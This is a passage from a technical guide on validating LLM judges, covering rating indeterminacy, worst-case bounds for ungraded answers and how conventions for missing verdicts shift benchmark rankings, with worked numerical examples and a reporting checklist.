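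Test cases with gaps that the judge can't detect from the prompt, such as a missing exclusion for opened headphones, need a separate group because they test the software around the judge rather than the judge.

Completeness checks need both versions of the removal test, because neither confirming that a record exists nor avoiding unsupported claims is enough. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested whether simple programs could tell what agent records still established after being damaged in eight set ways. On 64 synthetic cases, programs that checked only for the presence of a trace claimed too much 75% of the time. A program that checked each required property separately never claimed too much, but its average accuracy was only 56%.

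### When more than one grade is defensible

The removal test relies on each complete case having one correct grade, but for some criteria there isn't one. Two careful people might disagree about whether "Refunds close at 30 days. Yours is late." is rude, even if both knew the purchase date.

Builders usually validate a judge by asking several people to give each answer a single rating, treating the majority rating as correct, and measuring how often the judge matches it. This can lead them to choose the wrong judge when raters consider more than one rating reasonable, a condition Guerdan and colleagues call rating indeterminacy.

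Suppose the shop wants to review any reply that at least 30% of people could reasonably call rude. Everyone accepts "not rude" as a rating for the reply above, and 40% also accept "rude". The table compares people with two judges, each run many times. The figures are invented.

| Rater | Accepts "rude" | Accepts "not rude" | Picks "not rude" if allowed only one rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 100% | 100% |
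| Judge E | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Judge F | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When each rater may pick only one rating, Judge F agrees perfectly with people, while Judge E agrees half the time. But only Judge E would send the reply for review, as the shop wants. Judge E's judgments of which ratings are reasonable almost match people's, but it chooses "rude" when it has to pick one.

To measure this, the builder asks people and judges to mark every rating they consider reasonable. For each rating, the builder squares the difference between the share of the judge's runs that accept it and the share of people who accept it, then adds up the squares. Judge E scores (0.5 − 0.4)² + (1 − 1)² = 0.01, and Judge F scores (0 − 0.4)² + (1 − 1)² = 0.16. Lower is better on this measure, so the builder would pick Judge E.

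In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing a judge on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. In the worst case, judges chosen for agreeing with single ratings performed 31% worse than judges chosen for matching sets of acceptable ratings.

The tasks covered the toxicity of online comments, whether one sentence follows from another, the quality and accuracy of summaries, and two aspects of conversation. According to an August 2025 version of the study, Guerdan and colleagues took 200 items per task and asked each model to rate every item ten times, both by giving a single rating and by listing all reasonable ratings. They then measured how well the chosen judges matched people's decisions about which outputs to block, and how well they estimated how common a property was.

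In that version, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best as a judge of summary fluency on a measure that compares how often people and the judge pick each rating. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent, and using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

The main limitation is that the human datasets contained only single ratings, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values based on how the models behaved, and the usual measures generally did worse as the assumed rate rose. The results show how badly the usual method can fail, but not how often it fails with real raters.

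The study recommends four remedies, depending on the available data:

- If the builder can still change the task, it should say what raters must do when several ratings are reasonable, for example by choosing "Maybe".
- If that isn't possible, raters should mark all reasonable ratings.
- If the builder already has single ratings, people can rate a small sample both ways. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as having complete data.
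- If only single ratings exist, the builder should compare the full distribution of human ratings with the judge's, instead of comparing majority labels. The study suggests KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, with the human ratings as its first input. The measure that chose GPT-3.5 Turbo was KL divergence with the inputs reversed.

The same method can distinguish ambiguous cases from cases that lack context. The builder gives raters the missing fact and asks again which ratings are reasonable. If they now accept only one, the case lacked context, but if they still accept several, more information of that kind won't help.

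### Report a range for ungraded answers

Suppose a system submits 1,000 answers, and the judge grades 800 of them and passes 560. The pass rate among graded answers is 70%, but the rate for all 1,000 depends on the 200 ungraded ones. It could be anywhere from 56%, if all of those would fail, to 76%, if all of them would pass.

These limits are called worst-case bounds, and the economist Charles Manski is known for developing them for missing data. If coverage is c and the pass rate among graded answers is p, they are

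lower bound = c × p, upper bound = c × p + (1 − c).

The gap between the bounds always equals the ungraded share, which is 20 points here. Adding more answers of the same kind doesn't narrow the gap unless the judge grades a larger share of them.

Reporting 70% for all 1,000 answers assumes that the ungraded ones pass at the same rate as the rest. That is plausible if a logging fault affected requests at random, but not if the judge abstained because the answers were difficult. The weaker assumption that ungraded answers pass no more often than graded ones narrows the range to 56–70%.

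Knowing why the judge abstained can also narrow the range. Suppose a random logging fault caused 120 of the missing grades and low confidence caused the other 80. If the 120 answers pass at the usual 70% rate, they add 84 passes. Only the 80 low-confidence answers remain unknown, so the range is 64.4–72.4%.

The most reliable way to narrow the range is to grade a sample of the ungraded answers. If a better grader checks a random 50 of the 200 and passes 20, the estimated pass rate is 40% for the ungraded group and 56% + 0.2 × 40% = 64% overall. The 95% interval for the overall rate is about 62% to 67%, much narrower than the original 20-point range.

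All these ranges assume that the accepted verdicts are right. If up to 5% of the 800 could be wrong, the worst-case bounds widen to 52% (with 40 false passes) and 80% (with 40 false fails).

### How two systems can swap ranks

A system that produces more ungradable answers can look better if the report omits them. In this invented comparison, each system submitted 1,000 answers.

| System | Graded | Passed | Pass rate among graded | Pass rate if ungraded answers fail | Worst-case bounds |
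|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 800 | 560 | 70% | 56% | 56–76% |
| Y | 950 | 646 | 68% | 64.6% | 64.6–69.6% |

System X leads if the report leaves out ungraded answers, but System Y leads if it counts them as failures. The bounds on their pass rates overlap, so the data don't show which system is better. If both systems' ungraded answers would pass at the same rate, X is better only when that rate is above 57%.

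Comparing the systems only on questions where the judge graded both answers removes one source of unfairness, because it scores both systems on the same questions. But it doesn't show how they perform on the questions left out, which may be the hardest.

### How scoring conventions change published results

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much can depend on how missing verdicts are handled. It gave judges 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and so made 700 judgments. A pair counted as right if the judge chose the correct answer both times, or chose it once and declared a tie once. Two ties or two contradictory choices counted as wrong.

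One judge, Prometheus2-bgb-8x7b, often gave no usable verdict. The paper's text reports 215 invalid judgments out of 700, but its table lists 246, and only 246 makes the judge's results add up to 700. The invalid replies included "10/10", which is in the wrong format, and "Neither A nor B", which may be a deliberate refusal to choose. These two kinds of reply should be counted separately.

The judge's published score is 39.4%, or 138 of 350 pairs. The paper doesn't say exactly how it scored a pair with one right verdict and one invalid one. If such pairs counted as wrong, excluding every pair with an invalid judgment would raise the score to at least 61%, because the 246 invalid judgments affect at least 123 pairs and leave at most 227. The published score measures how often the judge is useful, while the higher figure measures how well it chooses when it reaches a verdict.

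Similar scores can also come from very different faults. Mistral-7B scored 7.4% with a prompt that didn't allow ties and 6.6% with one that did. With the first prompt, it chose whichever answer came first in 624 of 700 judgments, which shows a strong position bias. With the second, it declared a tie in 618, so it rarely chose between the answers.

The scoring rule also affects the baseline for random guessing. As on ContextualJudgeBench, a judge that guesses without ties and has to be right in both orders scores only 25%, yet Tan and colleagues compare all scores with 50%. The 50% baseline fits the reward models, so their scores of 59–64% are not directly comparable with the other judges' scores.

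Zhang and colleagues state clearly that they counted missing labels as wrong. In their main test, each model had to label 17 statements for each of 123 contracts, or 2,091 labels in total. Qwen-3.5-4B reached its token limit on six contracts before giving any labels, which left 102 missing. The table shows the results other conventions would have given, in percent. The middle column is calculated from the published results.

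| Model | Missing labels | Missing counted as wrong | Missing left out | Missing counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 102 | 74.2 | 78.0 | 79.1 |
| Jev | 0 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 17 | 79.1 | 79.8 | 80.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

Leaving out the missing labels would move Qwen-3.5-4B ahead of Jev, a cheaper system for fixed-choice questions, and Qwen-3.5-9B ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash stays ahead of the other four under every convention for handling missing labels.

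Counting the missing labels as wrong is reasonable here because the model under test never produced them. A report should count missing answers as failures of the system and missing verdicts as unknown. The builder should choose these rules before seeing which system they favour.

### The minimum to report

A reader needs four things to interpret a judge's results:

- **Coverage**, for each system and each rubric item. An overall figure of 80% could hide 95% for one system and 65% for another.
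- **Reasons for abstaining**, with a count for each. Missing facts, low confidence, rule overrides and unreadable replies should have separate counts. If some text was cut off, the truncation audit belongs here too.
- **Error rate among accepted verdicts**, with the number of verdicts that people checked and the upper bound on the error rate.
- **Worst-case bounds**, next to the pass rate among graded answers. If the report also gives a narrower range, it should state the assumption behind it.

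For the shop's 1,000 replies, the report could read as follows:

> The judge graded 800 of 1,000 replies (80% coverage). It left 120 ungraded because the order record was missing and 80 because its confidence was below the threshold. People checked 240 accepted verdicts and found 6 errors (2.5%, with a 95% upper bound of 4.9%). Of the graded replies, 70% passed. The overall pass rate is between 56% and 76%, depending on how many of the ungraded replies would pass, before allowing for errors in the accepted verdicts.
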